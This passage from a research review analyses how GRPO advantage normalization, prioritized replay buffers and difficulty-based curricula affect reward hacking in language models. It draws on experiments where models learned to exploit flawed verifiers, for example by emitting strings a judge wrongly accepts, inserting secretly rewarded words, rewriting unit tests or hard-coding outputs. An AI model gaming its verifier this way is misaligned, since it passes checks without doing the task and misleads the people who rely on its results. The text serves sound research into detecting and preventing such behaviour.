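The amount of honest reward available is a more serious complication. An exploit's *expected* advantage depends on how much more often the judge accepts it than the group's other answers. If the judge accepts a string 60 percent of the time and accepts 21 percent of responses overall, the string's expected advantage is about 0.96. If the judge accepts 64 percent of responses overall, the expected advantage falls to −0.08. Training would then make the string a little rarer, and multiplying its advantages by a constant would not reverse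 that. For many strings, then, easy prompts removed the incentive to use the exploit rather than just reducing it. Consistent with this, a score based on expected advantage was even better than exposure at separating the strings that spread from those that didn't, mainly because it ranked strings on easy prompts lower.

No run removed the division by the standard deviation, the step in GRPO that enlarges the advantage of rare successes. Lyu and colleagues calculated that without it, an accepted exploit would have an advantage of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard prompts and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones, still about 2.2 times as large on hard prompts. So if advantage size does explain the result, most of the effect comes from subtracting the group mean, which nearly every method of this kind does.

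*GARDO* (2025) reports that removing the division helped reduce reward hacking in image generation. Image reward models often give nearly equal scores, and the division magnifies the small differences between them. A judge that answers only yes or no can't produce such small differences, so the finding may not carry over to 0/1 rewards.

### Removing the reward where advantages are largest

The LeetCode experiments by Li and colleagues come closer to testing the role of large advantages, because Li and colleagues audited low-acceptance groups in some runs and random groups in others. They penalized each hack that an audit caught, so that its reward was below an ordinary failure's by the same amount that a pass's reward was above it.

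Auditing the low-acceptance groups brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three repetitions. When random groups were audited instead, hacking rose to between 36 and 52 percent of rollouts by the end, not far from the 53 percent in a run without audits. Early on, hacks were 1.2 to 1.4 times as common in the low-acceptance groups, which seems too small a difference to explain such different outcomes unless the exploits in those groups also mattered more.

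A second comparison suggests that high-advantage exploits were not essential to the spread. Li and colleagues also ran versions in which a caught hack received the same reward as an ordinary failure, which removed its positive advantage without actively discouraging the behavior. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest accepted rollouts then left hacking at 46 percent, no better than the 42 percent left by auditing eight random groups. However, hacking was already well established when these runs began, and exploits with modest advantages in the remaining groups were apparently numerous enough to sustain it. These were single runs, and they don't show whether high-advantage exploits matter more when hacking is just beginning.

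### A planted keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Prime Intellect, a company that offers tools and computing power for training AI models, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

The visible score measured how well the text followed the instructions, and the hidden score was 1 if the word appeared and 0 otherwise. The prompt never mentioned the word. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

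In one set of runs, the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, with no other instructions. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Expected number per step | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
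| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Words that were more common at the start spread sooner. This is expected, because this reward accepts the word every time, so more common words are rewarded more often. The differences among the rarest words are less certain because they probably rest on only a few stories. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three.

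"Copper" spread to half the stories in 45 steps from an exposure of 0.4 per step. In the main experiment with the math judges, no string spread within 300 steps from an exposure below 1.92. In the two-string runs, the only strings that spread from such a low exposure followed another exploit. Prime Intellect's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 100 times higher than in the math experiments, and the models and tasks were different. A safe level of exposure measured in one setup is therefore weak evidence of what is safe in another.

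"Tuesday" may also have been slow because it is harder to fit into a forest story than "copper", which can appear as a copper key or copper-colored leaves. The model began to write a different type of story to fit "Tuesday" in, and nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points.

### The effect of how hard the visible task is

In a second set of runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the prompt was the same throughout. The prompt listed rules such as writing exactly five sentences and using no commas. Prime Intellect changed only how the visible score counted these rules.

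| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

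The word "silver" spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, nearly as fast when the model had already mastered it, and more slowly when the model could still improve. Prime Intellect also added a rule against any word containing the letter "v". This made it impossible to use "silver" and follow every rule, but it encouraged the hack, because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score soon stopped rising.

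The explanation is similar to the one for small side rewards in GRPO. If every response in a group earns the same visible score, only the hidden word makes one response's reward higher than another's. If the visible scores vary, they account for part of each advantage. Suppose the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation and the two parts of the reward vary independently. The word's effect on the advantage is then about 71 percent of its full size when both parts have the same standard deviation, and about 45 percent when the visible part's standard deviation is twice as large.

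Prime Intellect, a company, did these small runs itself on one small model and gives a single figure for each setting. When Deng and colleagues repeated their own runs, models trained with the same recipe often started hacking at quite different steps, so the differences between 47, 51 and 58 steps could easily be chance. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is harder to attribute to chance.

### Exploits that replace an answer and exploits that add to it

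The two experiments seem to conflict on easy tasks. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy prompts, while in Prime Intellect's runs hacking developed faster on a task the model had already mastered than on a moderately hard one. The results probably differ because the exploits were of different kinds.

A response consisting of "{" replaces an honest answer, so on an easy problem the policy gives up an answer that the judge would probably accept for at most the same reward. In contrast, the model can add the word "silver" to an honest answer without losing reward, however good the text already is. If the hidden score has a weight of 0.2, a text that follows every rule earns 0.8 without the word and 1.0 with it.

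An exploit that replaces honest answers therefore has a smaller reward advantage as the policy gets better at the task, and it stops spreading once the verifier accepts ordinary answers as often as it accepts the exploit. An exploit that adds to honest answers continues to earn extra reward until nearly every response includes it, and mastering the task removes the other reward differences that were competing with it. The two experiments agree on tasks the policy can't do, where neither kind of exploit has to compete with successful honest answers. No one has yet tested both kinds in the same setup, so this explanation remains an inference.

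Other studies of exploits that replace honest work are consistent with it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) concludes that coding models turn to rewriting the tests when solving the problems correctly does not earn them enough reward. Using *CATCH* (2026), a set of coding environments with deliberate loopholes, Lyu and colleagues likewise found that the start of hacking depends on the model's initial tendency to hack and on how hard it is to earn reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) made use of this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, where they needed hacking models for a study of detection and kept only the harder math problems so that the models would explore the loophole.

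In their rubric experiments, Wang and colleagues used exploits that add something to an answer. The judge gave each response its ordinary score, plus 0.5 if it showed the planted bias, such as praising itself. Over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, they used an odds ratio to measure whether responses with the biased feature were more or less likely to be good. A ratio of 1 means no association, and lower values mean the feature appeared mostly in poor responses.

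In the two runs with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, hacking began at steps 478 and 460. In the three runs with ratios from 0.91 to 1.09, it began between steps 68 and 116. This is a correlation from only six runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that accompanies good answers spreads along with them, because training reinforces everything in a successful response. The two kinds of exploit also differ in this respect, since a lone "{" never appears in a correct solution and so can't spread this way.

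If an exploit replaces honest answers, favoring high-advantage samples would help it mainly on hard prompts. When the exploit is added to honest answers instead, the highest-scoring rollouts in a group tend to be good answers that also contain it, so favoring them could reinforce the exploit at every level of difficulty.

### A small number of bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied an exploit that entered the training data by accident, whereas researchers chose the exploit in the experiments with judges and keywords. In the task, a model must combine a set of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file that states the problem and another that tests the solution, and it can edit both. It can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The reward depends only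 on the test, while a hidden check records whether the answer is right.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO directly, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the models that had not on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2 percent that passed by cheating. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the larger models went from almost no hacking to a peak of 80 to 90 percent. Two smaller models stayed below 20 percent, and one large model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly hacked at all. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning one of the most affected models, hacking stayed near zero and about 78 percent of its answers were correct.

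The examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the models chose. One of the models that learned to hack without fine-tuning always changed the target. A model that had seen the examples rewrote the test almost every time. Both exploits earned the full reward, so the false-positive rate can't explain the choice. The difference probably reflects what each policy tended to produce at the start, although the models also differed in size.

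Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. All three models started hacking latest when trained on the 5 percent set. The effect on the final level of hacking varied. Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking in about 80 percent of responses with every set, so a larger share of hacks only made hacking start earlier. In Qwen2.5-3B, hacking leveled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent set but reached roughly half with the other two. A selection rule that gives exploits more weight might likewise make hacking start earlier, with or without raising its final level.

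### Discovery and amplification

Hacking can be slow to start because the policy has not yet produced a rewarded exploit, or because training has not yet reinforced the exploit enough. Reweighting or replaying existing rollouts can affect only the second delay, amplification.

Let E be an exploit's exposure in rewarded copies per step. As long as the policy hasn't changed, the chance that no rewarded copy appears in T steps is about

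e^(−E × T)

and when E is small, the average wait for the first copy is about 1/E steps. With an exposure of 0.003, the first copy takes about 333 steps on average, and there is a 41 percent chance that it never appears in a run of 300 steps. Giving high-advantage rollouts ten times the weight would not shorten this wait at all. Choosing different prompts might, if the policy is more likely to produce the exploit on them, and so would generating more rollouts.

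In the experiments with planted strings, the model discovered the string almost immediately. A string with an exposure of two usually receives its first reward in the first step or two, but the curve fitted by Lyu and colleagues puts its onset near step 138. Nearly all of the delay came from amplification, which took hundreds of rewarded copies. If onset depends on the total weight of those copies, a rule that doubled their weight could cut the delay roughly in half, though no one has yet tested this. The rule would also increase the weight of equally rare honest successes.

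An exploit can also appear without spreading. Lyu and colleagues counted only five empty answers among 76,800 rollouts in one run with an unmodified policy and a vulnerable judge. Wang and colleagues planted biases in eight settings and saw no hacking in two, which they attribute to the rarity of the rewarded behavior on those tasks. They suspect that hacking would have required much longer training. It is unclear whether the policy never earned the bonus in those runs or earned it too rarely for training to reinforce the behavior.

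Amplification also depends on whether an exploit learned on one prompt carries over to others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to transfer hacking between problems. Deng and colleagues saw the effect of transfer in their runs with visible example tests. At first, most of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary mistakes and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Both kinds of program earned the full reward, so frequency alone would have favored the ordinary mistakes. But each mistake is specific to its problem, while returning fixed outputs for the examples works on almost any problem.

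Deng and colleagues also found that the initial hacking rate was not enough to predict onset. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the point where half of all rollouts were hacks. This is compatible with exposure predicting successfully in the judge experiments, because Lyu and colleagues predicted which of several exploits would spread first in one policy under one training recipe. Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes, and their measure of onset includes most of the time an exploit takes to spread.

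In the same experiments, generating more rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a larger sample being more likely to include a rare hack. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raises the total from 256 to 1,024 rollouts per step. But it also quadruples the number of rewarded copies of the hack per step, and in GRPO a lone success has a larger advantage in a larger group. The runs do not separate these three effects.

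Prime Intellect concludes from the "Tuesday" run that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because "Tuesday" still appeared about once every five steps. In 100 steps of 128 rollouts each, an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability per rollout would have about a 1.3 percent chance of appearing at all.

However, it is hard to show that an exploit is that rare. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method for estimating the probability of exploits that are still too rare to sample directly, but early in training its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Lyu and colleagues sampled directly, drawing 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each pool, and calculated that a string absent from all of them could still have an exposure of up to 0.19 rewarded copies per step. "Tuesday" spread to nearly half of all stories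 in 100 steps from about that exposure.

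## Replay buffers that favor surprising or high-advantage experience

In the experiments with planted exploits, models learned an exploit only after hundreds of rewarded copies. A replay buffer can supply some of these by replaying the same copies several times, and a priority rule sets how often it replays each one.

### Replaying surprises

Schaul and colleagues set out to improve Atari agents that kept their last million transitions in memory and learned from random batches of 32, using each transition eight times on average. They invented a task called Blind Cliffwalk to show that random sampling is wasteful when success is rare. The agent must pick the right one of two actions n times in a row, and a single wrong choice ends the attempt. Random play succeeds once in 2^n attempts on average, so the memory holds very few successes among many similar failures. Replaying the transitions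 with the largest TD errors greatly reduced the number of updates the agent needed to learn the task.

On 57 Atari games, the two versions of prioritized replay matched the median performance of uniform replay after 38 and 47 percent of the training time. They also shortened the long initial period in which the baseline agent made no progress in some games. A similar delay occurs before an agent begins to exploit a faulty reward. The priority rule treats faulty and genuine rewards alike, because a rare reward of either kind produces the same large error.

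Drawing some transitions more often than others changes what the agent learns as well as how fast. The value of a state is an average over everything that can follow it, and a sample with too many surprising outcomes gives the wrong average. Schaul and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by an importance-sampling weight:

w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

N is the number of transitions in memory, P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i, and β sets the strength of the correction, with 0 meaning no correction. If a memory holds two transitions that the algorithm draws 80 and 20 percent of the time, their weights at β = 1 are 0.625 and 2.5. Multiplying each weight by its transition's probability gives 0.5, so both transitions have the same average influence as under uniform sampling. The method also rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, so the correction can only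 shrink updates.

In the version that uses α = 0.6, β starts at 0.4 and rises to 1 by the end of training. Schaul and colleagues expected the bias to matter most near the end, when the agent's estimates are settling. At the starting values, a transition's average effect on the estimates is proportional to |δ|^1.36, compared with |δ| under uniform replay. The correction is therefore weakest early in training, when an exploit is more likely to be new and to benefit from the extra weight.

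### When an exploit stops being surprising

Suppose an agent expects no reward from a state, but a bug in the game gives it 10 points there. The TD error is 10, just as it would be if the agent had earned the points. With a step size of 0.1, each replay reduces the error by a tenth, to 9, then 8.1, and below 1 after 22 replays. By then the transition has a low priority, but the agent values the exploit at more than 9 points and will keep choosing it.

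High TD error then spreads backward from the exploit. The step before it now leads to a state worth more than the agent expected, so that step's TD error rises, and later so does the error of the step before that. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Mohammad Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) plotted this pattern in a chain of 50 states with a reward at the far end. In the simplest case, where the agent stored a separate value for each state, replay concentrated first on the rewarded transition and then on the states leading up to it. Prioritized replay would therefore help an agent learn a consistent exploit and the route to it, and then shift to other transitions. It should affect when hacking starts more than the level it finally reaches.

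Random errors in the reward stay surprising however often the agent replays them. If a verifier randomly accepts a certain wrong output 10 percent of the time, the correct value of that output is 0.1. Even after the agent has learned this value, each acceptance still produces a prediction error of 0.9 and each rejection an error of 0.1.

Schaul and colleagues warned that TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy or when a transition contains nothing the agent can learn. To handle such cases better, they tried setting priority by how much a transition's error had changed since its last replay. This did no better in preliminary experiments, though they pointed out that their games contained little randomness. They also clipped rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1, so a bug that gave 10,000 points would have had no more priority than one that gave a single point.

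Without the importance-sampling correction, this kind of noise can make an exploit look better than it is. At α = 1, the algorithm draws an acceptance in proportion to its error, 1 − V, and each draw raises the estimate V by an amount that is also proportional to 1 − V. Rejections lower the estimate in the same way, in proportion to V. The estimate settles where the two balance:

0.1 × (1 − V)² = 0.9 × V²

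The solution is V = 0.25, two and a half times the correct value. If an honest action reliably earns 0.2, an agent with this form of prioritized replay will prefer the exploit, whereas one with uniform replay will not. The estimate would be about 0.17 at Schaul and colleagues' starting settings and 0.1 with the full correction. The calculation assumes a simple agent that stores a separate value for each action. The bias can also work against an exploit. If the verifier accepted the output 90 percent of the time, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.75 instead of the correct 0.9.

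### Tests with noisy rewards

Mohammad Panahi and colleagues tested how well prioritized replay handles noise. They stripped the method down so that priority equals the TD error, with no exponent, correction or uniform sampling mixed in. They compared this version with Schaul and colleagues' full method and with a new one, expected-error replay, in which a second learned function predicts the average TD error in each state. That prediction serves as the priority, so random highs and lows largely cancel out.

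The task was to predict the value of each state in a Markov chain whose final reward included random noise. The noise averaged zero but was lopsided, so errors in one direction were larger and rarer than errors in the other. Mohammad Panahi's thesis of the same title (2024) notes that the stripped-down version never learned the correct values over 30 runs. The full method handled the noise well, and expected-error replay performed between the two. This fits the calculation above, because an uncorrected priority gives too much weight to rare, large errors.

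Expected-error replay would protect an agent against an output that the verifier accepts by chance, but not against an exploit that the verifier always rewards, because the average error for that exploit is large until the agent has learned its value.

The same experiments cast doubt on whether prioritized replay reliably speeds up learning. On the 50-state chain, prioritized agents learned to predict values faster than uniform ones, but the gain was smaller with neural networks than with a separate value for each state. With a neural network, the stripped-down version's error rose at first. Mohammad Panahi and colleagues suspect that the network generalized from the oversampled reward and overestimated nearby states. If that reward came from an exploit, the same overestimation could draw an agent toward the exploit from largely unrelated states.

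When the agents also had to choose their own actions, no version consistently beat uniform replay. This held on the chain and on four other small control tasks, each with 100 runs per method. If prioritization doesn't reliably help agents learn genuine rewards sooner, it may not reliably help them learn faulty ones sooner either. However, the gains were substantial on Atari games, which are much larger problems.

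*Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a TD error depends on the agent's estimate for the next state, and that estimate may be wrong. The paper's method, ReaPER, lowers a transition's priority when later steps of the same attempt still have large errors. Compared with ordinary prioritized replay, ReaPER reached the maximum score 21 to 29 percent sooner on three simple tasks, and its peak scores on five Atari games were 30 percent higher on average.

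ReaPER treats the last step of an attempt as the most reliable, because the target there comes directly from the environment and involves no estimate. Language models usually receive their reward at that point, when a verifier scores the finished answer. ReaPER corrects for errors in the agent's predictions but assumes that the reward is right, so it would treat the reward from a newly discovered exploit as fully reliable.

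### Replaying individual rollouts in GRPO

Yoo and colleagues' method replays GRPO rollouts according to the size of their advantage. At each training step, the policy generates eight answers to each of 256 math problems. The algorithm drops every group of eight in which all the answers passed or all failed, which removes about half the rollouts for a 4-billion-parameter model. After the first 20 steps, it also draws half as many old rollouts from a buffer as there are new ones left, with probability proportional to |A|^0.5, where A is a rollout's advantage. It updates the policy on the new and old rollouts together, then adds the new ones to the buffer and deletes any that are more than 10 steps old.

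With these settings, replay favors rare successes only mildly. The buffer holds about ten steps' worth of rollouts and each step draws half a step's worth, so the algorithm replays each rollout 0.5 times on average before it expires. Given the success rates that Yoo and colleagues measured for the 4-billion-parameter model before training, it would replay a lone success in a group of eight about 0.9 times, and each success in a group with five about 0.5 times. Counting the first use, it would learn from the lone success 1.9 times and from each of the five 1.5 times. In plain GRPO, the lone success already has 3.4 times as much influence as one of the five because its advantage is larger, and replay raises this to about 4.4 times.

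Yoo and colleagues deliberately leave out the importance-sampling correction, which would cancel this preference. They do limit the influence of old answers whose probability has changed a lot since the policy generated them, but this doesn't undo the preference.

After 200 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29.43 percent accuracy on five math benchmarks when trained with replay, compared with 27.77 percent when trained with plain GRPO. The gain of 1.66 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.25 points across the three replay runs, so chance may explain part of it. Two smaller models gained about 0.6 points each. An 8-billion-parameter model, trained in a single run with smaller batches, gained 0.13 points.

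Yoo and colleagues also varied the replay rule for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting.

| Replay rule | Age limit | Average accuracy | Problems solved in at least one of several tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | – | 15.75% | 27.64% |
| Uniform | 10 steps | 16.19% | 28.96% |
| Advantage, α = 0.5 | 10 steps | 16.58% | 32.35% |
| Advantage, α = 1 | 10 steps | 15.96% | 27.39% |
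| Advantage, α = 0.5 | 1 step | 16.49% | 29.59% |
| Advantage, α = 0.5 | 30 steps | 16.01% | 27.34% |
| Advantage, α = 0.5 | 60 steps | 15.28% | 26.66% |

The runs in the second and third rows differed only in how the algorithm drew old rollouts, so comparing them isolates the effect of prioritization. Prioritization added 0.39 points to average accuracy and 3.39 points to the share of problems solved at least once. The 3.39-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the prioritized method averaged 30.32 percent on that measure across three runs with the same settings, with a standard deviation of 1.98 points.

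These results neither show nor rule out faster reward hacking. Yoo and colleagues trained only on math problems with checkable answers, did not look for exploits, and report no results beyond step 200. They graded the trained models with a different answer checker from the one used in training, so the gains did not come merely from quirks of the training checker. But both checkers look only at the final answer, so a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning would pass both.

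Their data also indicate when advantage-based replay would favor an exploit. Replay gives the highest priority to a rollout that is the only success or the only failure in its group. In groups with such a rollout, it was a success 99 percent of the time for the 4-billion-parameter model before training, and 86 percent of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model, which solved more of the problems. The stronger the policy is relative to its tasks, the more of this extra weight goes to rare failures, which can't reinforce an exploit.

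Compared with plain GRPO, replay also made correct answers 23 to 34 percent longer relative to incorrect ones. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this happens because replay reinforces rare solutions to hard problems, which tend to be long. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, replay would also spread the features of an exploit that produced many of those rare successes.

### Priority from reward, difficulty or confidence

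Other replay methods for language models use different priorities, and not all of them favor a lone exploit. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* introduces FreshPER, which gives each stored attempt the priority

(|reward| + a small constant) × e^(−age/τ)

The time constant τ is usually 500 training steps. This priority depends on the size of the reward, not on how rare the success was. With a 0/1 reward, a lone exploit is replayed no more often than a routine success of the same age, although both are replayed far more often than failures. An exploit is favored only if its reward is higher than that of a legitimate success. FreshPER raises the priority to the power 0.6, so an exploit with three times the reward would be replayed 1.9 times as often.

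Without the age term, prioritized replay did worse than no replay on all seven main tasks. On an easy version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the best score was −0.91 without the age term, 0.49 with no replay and 2.30 with the full method. Old high-priority attempts can therefore hurt performance. But this was not reward hacking, because the training reward was poor. The experiments didn't include uniform replay, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from prioritization and how much from reusing old data.

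*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses difficulty and confidence to choose which experience to replay. Its buffer stores only accepted answers and sorts questions into buckets by how many of the latest eight attempts passed. The algorithm favors questions that the policy solves about half the time. For each selected question, it replays the stored answer with the lowest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the current policy is about each token.

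The preference for half-solved questions protects only weakly against lone exploits. The bucket of questions solved once in eight attempts gets 93 percent as much weight as the half-solved bucket. The method replays one answer per question, so a lone accepted answer is always the one replayed when its question is drawn. If the buckets were equally large, a lone exploit would be nearly five times as likely to be replayed as any one of five accepted answers to an easier question. For a weak policy, the bucket of hard questions is much larger, so each question in it is less likely to be drawn.

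When the buffer holds both honest answers and exploits for the same question, the rule replays the one with the lowest entropy. Zhan and colleagues chose this rule because low entropy went with better reasoning. They had another language model judge the reasoning in answers with a correct final result, and those with valid reasoning had lower entropy on average. But an exploit may also have low entropy. Once a policy has learned to answer with a fixed string such as "{", it has little uncertainty about that string, so the rule could come to favor it.

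Zhan and colleagues describe a risk close to reward hacking, a "snowball effect" in which replay repeats a flawed answer that happened to pass until the flaw becomes a habit. Their models often added pointless code to math answers. At medium difficulty, the judge found valid reasoning in 54.5 percent of answers with code and 64.7 percent of those without. This is only a correlation, and their experiment with the replay rule gives limited support for the snowball effect. Replaying the answers with the highest entropy, meaning the most uncertain ones, gave an average score of 46.0, compared with 48.3 for those with the lowest. But replaying answers at random gave 46.3, only slightly better than replaying the highest-entropy ones, and training without replay gave 45.3.

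In the judge's results, flawed successes also become more common as problems get harder. Among answers without code, it rejected the reasoning in 27 percent on easy questions, 35 percent on medium ones and 44 percent on hard ones. Weighting by advantage favors flawed answers over sound ones under these conditions, although here too the gap is much smaller than in the worked example with lone successes.

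### Selection within a batch

An algorithm can also favor high-advantage rollouts without a buffer by discarding some new rollouts before the update. Yoo and colleagues describe two such methods. CPPO removes the rollouts with the smallest absolute advantages. PODS keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts in each group so that the remaining rewards vary as much as possible.

CPPO and PODS would both keep a lone exploit. Its advantage is much larger than those of the failures in its group, so CPPO would remove the failures first. For PODS, suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains one accepted exploit and the algorithm keeps four rollouts. Before selection, the exploit's advantage is 3.87, so it contributes 0.24 to the update when averaged over 16 rollouts. After selection, it contributes 0.97 if the algorithm keeps the original advantage, or 0.43 if it recalculates the advantage from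 the four remaining rollouts. In a group with eight successes, the accepted rollouts together contribute 0.5 both before and after selection.

A lone success usually has a limited effect because it is only one rollout in its group. This kind of selection removes much of that limit, so it could favor a new exploit more strongly than Yoo and colleagues' buffer does. But it uses each exploit only once, with an up-to-date score.

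### Stored exploits with outdated scores

A replay buffer can keep reinforcing an exploit based on an outdated advantage. In Yoo and colleagues' method, each stored rollout keeps its original advantage, since recalculating it would mean generating the whole group again. As an exploit spreads, new rollouts that use it get smaller advantages, which normally slows it down. Replay weakens this effect because a rollout stored as the only success in a group of eight keeps its advantage of 2.65.

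The age limit keeps this effect small in most cases, because an exploit that takes hundreds of steps to spread changes little in 10. But in one of Prime Intellect's runs, a rewarded word went from 8 percent of stories to half of them in 11 steps. In a run like that, even a 10-step buffer would hold badly outdated advantages. FreshPER's default setting halves a rollout's priority only about every 350 steps, so it could keep replaying old exploits for much longer.

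The problem is more serious when engineers fix a flaw in the verifier mid-run. New copies of the exploit then fail, but the buffer still contains old copies marked as successes. In a group of eight where one honest answer passes, a newly rejected exploit has an advantage of −0.38. If all rollouts have gradients of the same size, one replayed copy at +2.65 cancels seven of these rejections. Yoo and colleagues' age limit would remove the old copies within about 10 steps of the fix.

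ExGRPO avoids frozen advantages by comparing each stored answer with seven new answers to the same question, but this can make the problem of outdated rewards worse. ExGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a stored exploit's advantage is 1 minus the group's acceptance rate. If four of the seven new answers pass by using the same exploit, the stored copy has an advantage of 0.375. Once the verifier is fixed, those four fail. If no other new answer passes and the buffer still records the old reward, the stored exploit is the only success in its group and its advantage rises to 0.875. To prevent this, the fixed verifier must rescore the stored answer before its advantage is recalculated.

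### The missing comparison

None of these replay studies compared prioritized with uniform replay under a reward that the policy could hack. Yoo and colleagues came closest, comparing the two on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but they measured only accuracy on math problems. Repeating their comparison with a judge that accepts planted strings, like those Lyu and colleagues used, would directly test whether prioritized replay accelerates reward hacking.

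The effect might be hard to detect. With Yoo and colleagues' settings, the algorithm would learn from an accepted exploit on Lyu and colleagues' hard prompts about 1.8 times, compared with 1.5 times under uniform replay. If onset depends on the total weight of the rewarded copies, prioritization would make hacking start about 16 percent sooner. That difference is smaller than the 23.5 percent average error in Deng and colleagues' predictions of onset. A convincing test would need many runs, or a stronger setting such as α = 1 with more replayed rollouts per step.

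## Choosing tasks by difficulty

A curriculum determines which tasks the policy attempts, so unlike advantage weighting and replay, it can change how soon the first rewarded exploit appears. Many curricula for language models estimate a task's difficulty from its acceptance rate, which an accepted exploit raises as much as a correct answer does.

### Dropping tasks that give no signal

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and university partners, includes a rule called *dynamic sampling*. The algorithm generates 16 rollouts for each prompt, drops every prompt whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and draws more prompts until it has a full batch of 512. Adding this rule to the rest of the recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, from 42 to 50 percent.

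Now take a task that the policy can't solve, with a verifier that accepts a certain exploit. Let a be the probability that a rollout on this task is an accepted exploit. Dynamic sampling keeps the task with probability

1 − (1 − a)^16 − a^16

The table compares this with a stricter filter that keeps a task only if the verifier accepts between 25 and 75 percent of its 16 rollouts.

| Rollouts that are accepted exploits (a) | Chance that dynamic sampling keeps the task | Chance that the 25–75 percent filter keeps it |
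|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | 56% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 81% | 7% |
| 25% | 99% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 81% | 7% |
| 99% | 15% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

As the exploit spreads, an unsolvable task looks like one the policy is starting to learn. Suppose 40 percent of the tasks in a pool are unsolvable and the policy solves the rest about half the time. At first, dynamic sampling leaves the unsolvable tasks out of the batch. Their share rises to 9 percent when the exploit appears in 1 percent of rollouts, and to 35 percent when it appears in 10 percent. Once the exploit always works, dynamic sampling drops these tasks again, just as it drops tasks the policy has mastered. The policy keeps the exploit, and the tasks no longer produce any update that could favor an honest attempt.

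However, dynamic sampling doesn't favor exploits over correct answers. The groups it drops have advantages of zero, so they would have contributed nothing to a plain GRPO update. If it drops half the groups, refilling the batch doubles the number of useful groups per update, which doubles both the rewarded exploits and the correct answers that the model learns from. Hacking could then start after fewer updates, but not after fewer rollouts. Even the gain in ordinary learning is uncertain. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that after accuracy peaked around step 75, dynamic sampling held back further improvement.

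Two later methods give hard tasks more influence. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for discarding most hard prompts, and generates more rollouts for them. The extra rollouts would speed up the discovery of exploits as well as solutions. An exploit with a 1 percent chance per rollout has a 15 percent chance of appearing in 16 rollouts and 47 percent in 64. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantages of rare correct answers on hard prompts. With a flawed verifier, the method would also increase the advantages of exploits that the verifier accepts.

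### Preferring tasks the policy solves half the time

In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested stricter filters, with ranges from 10–90 percent to 40–60 percent. On math benchmarks, balanced filtering overtook plain GRPO with less than half as many updates and raised average accuracy by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

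Their theoretical argument concerns how far the starting policy is from the policy that would be best for the given reward. If the verifier accepts a share p of the rollouts on a task, they state that this distance, measured by KL divergence, is at least

p(1 − p) / (2β²)

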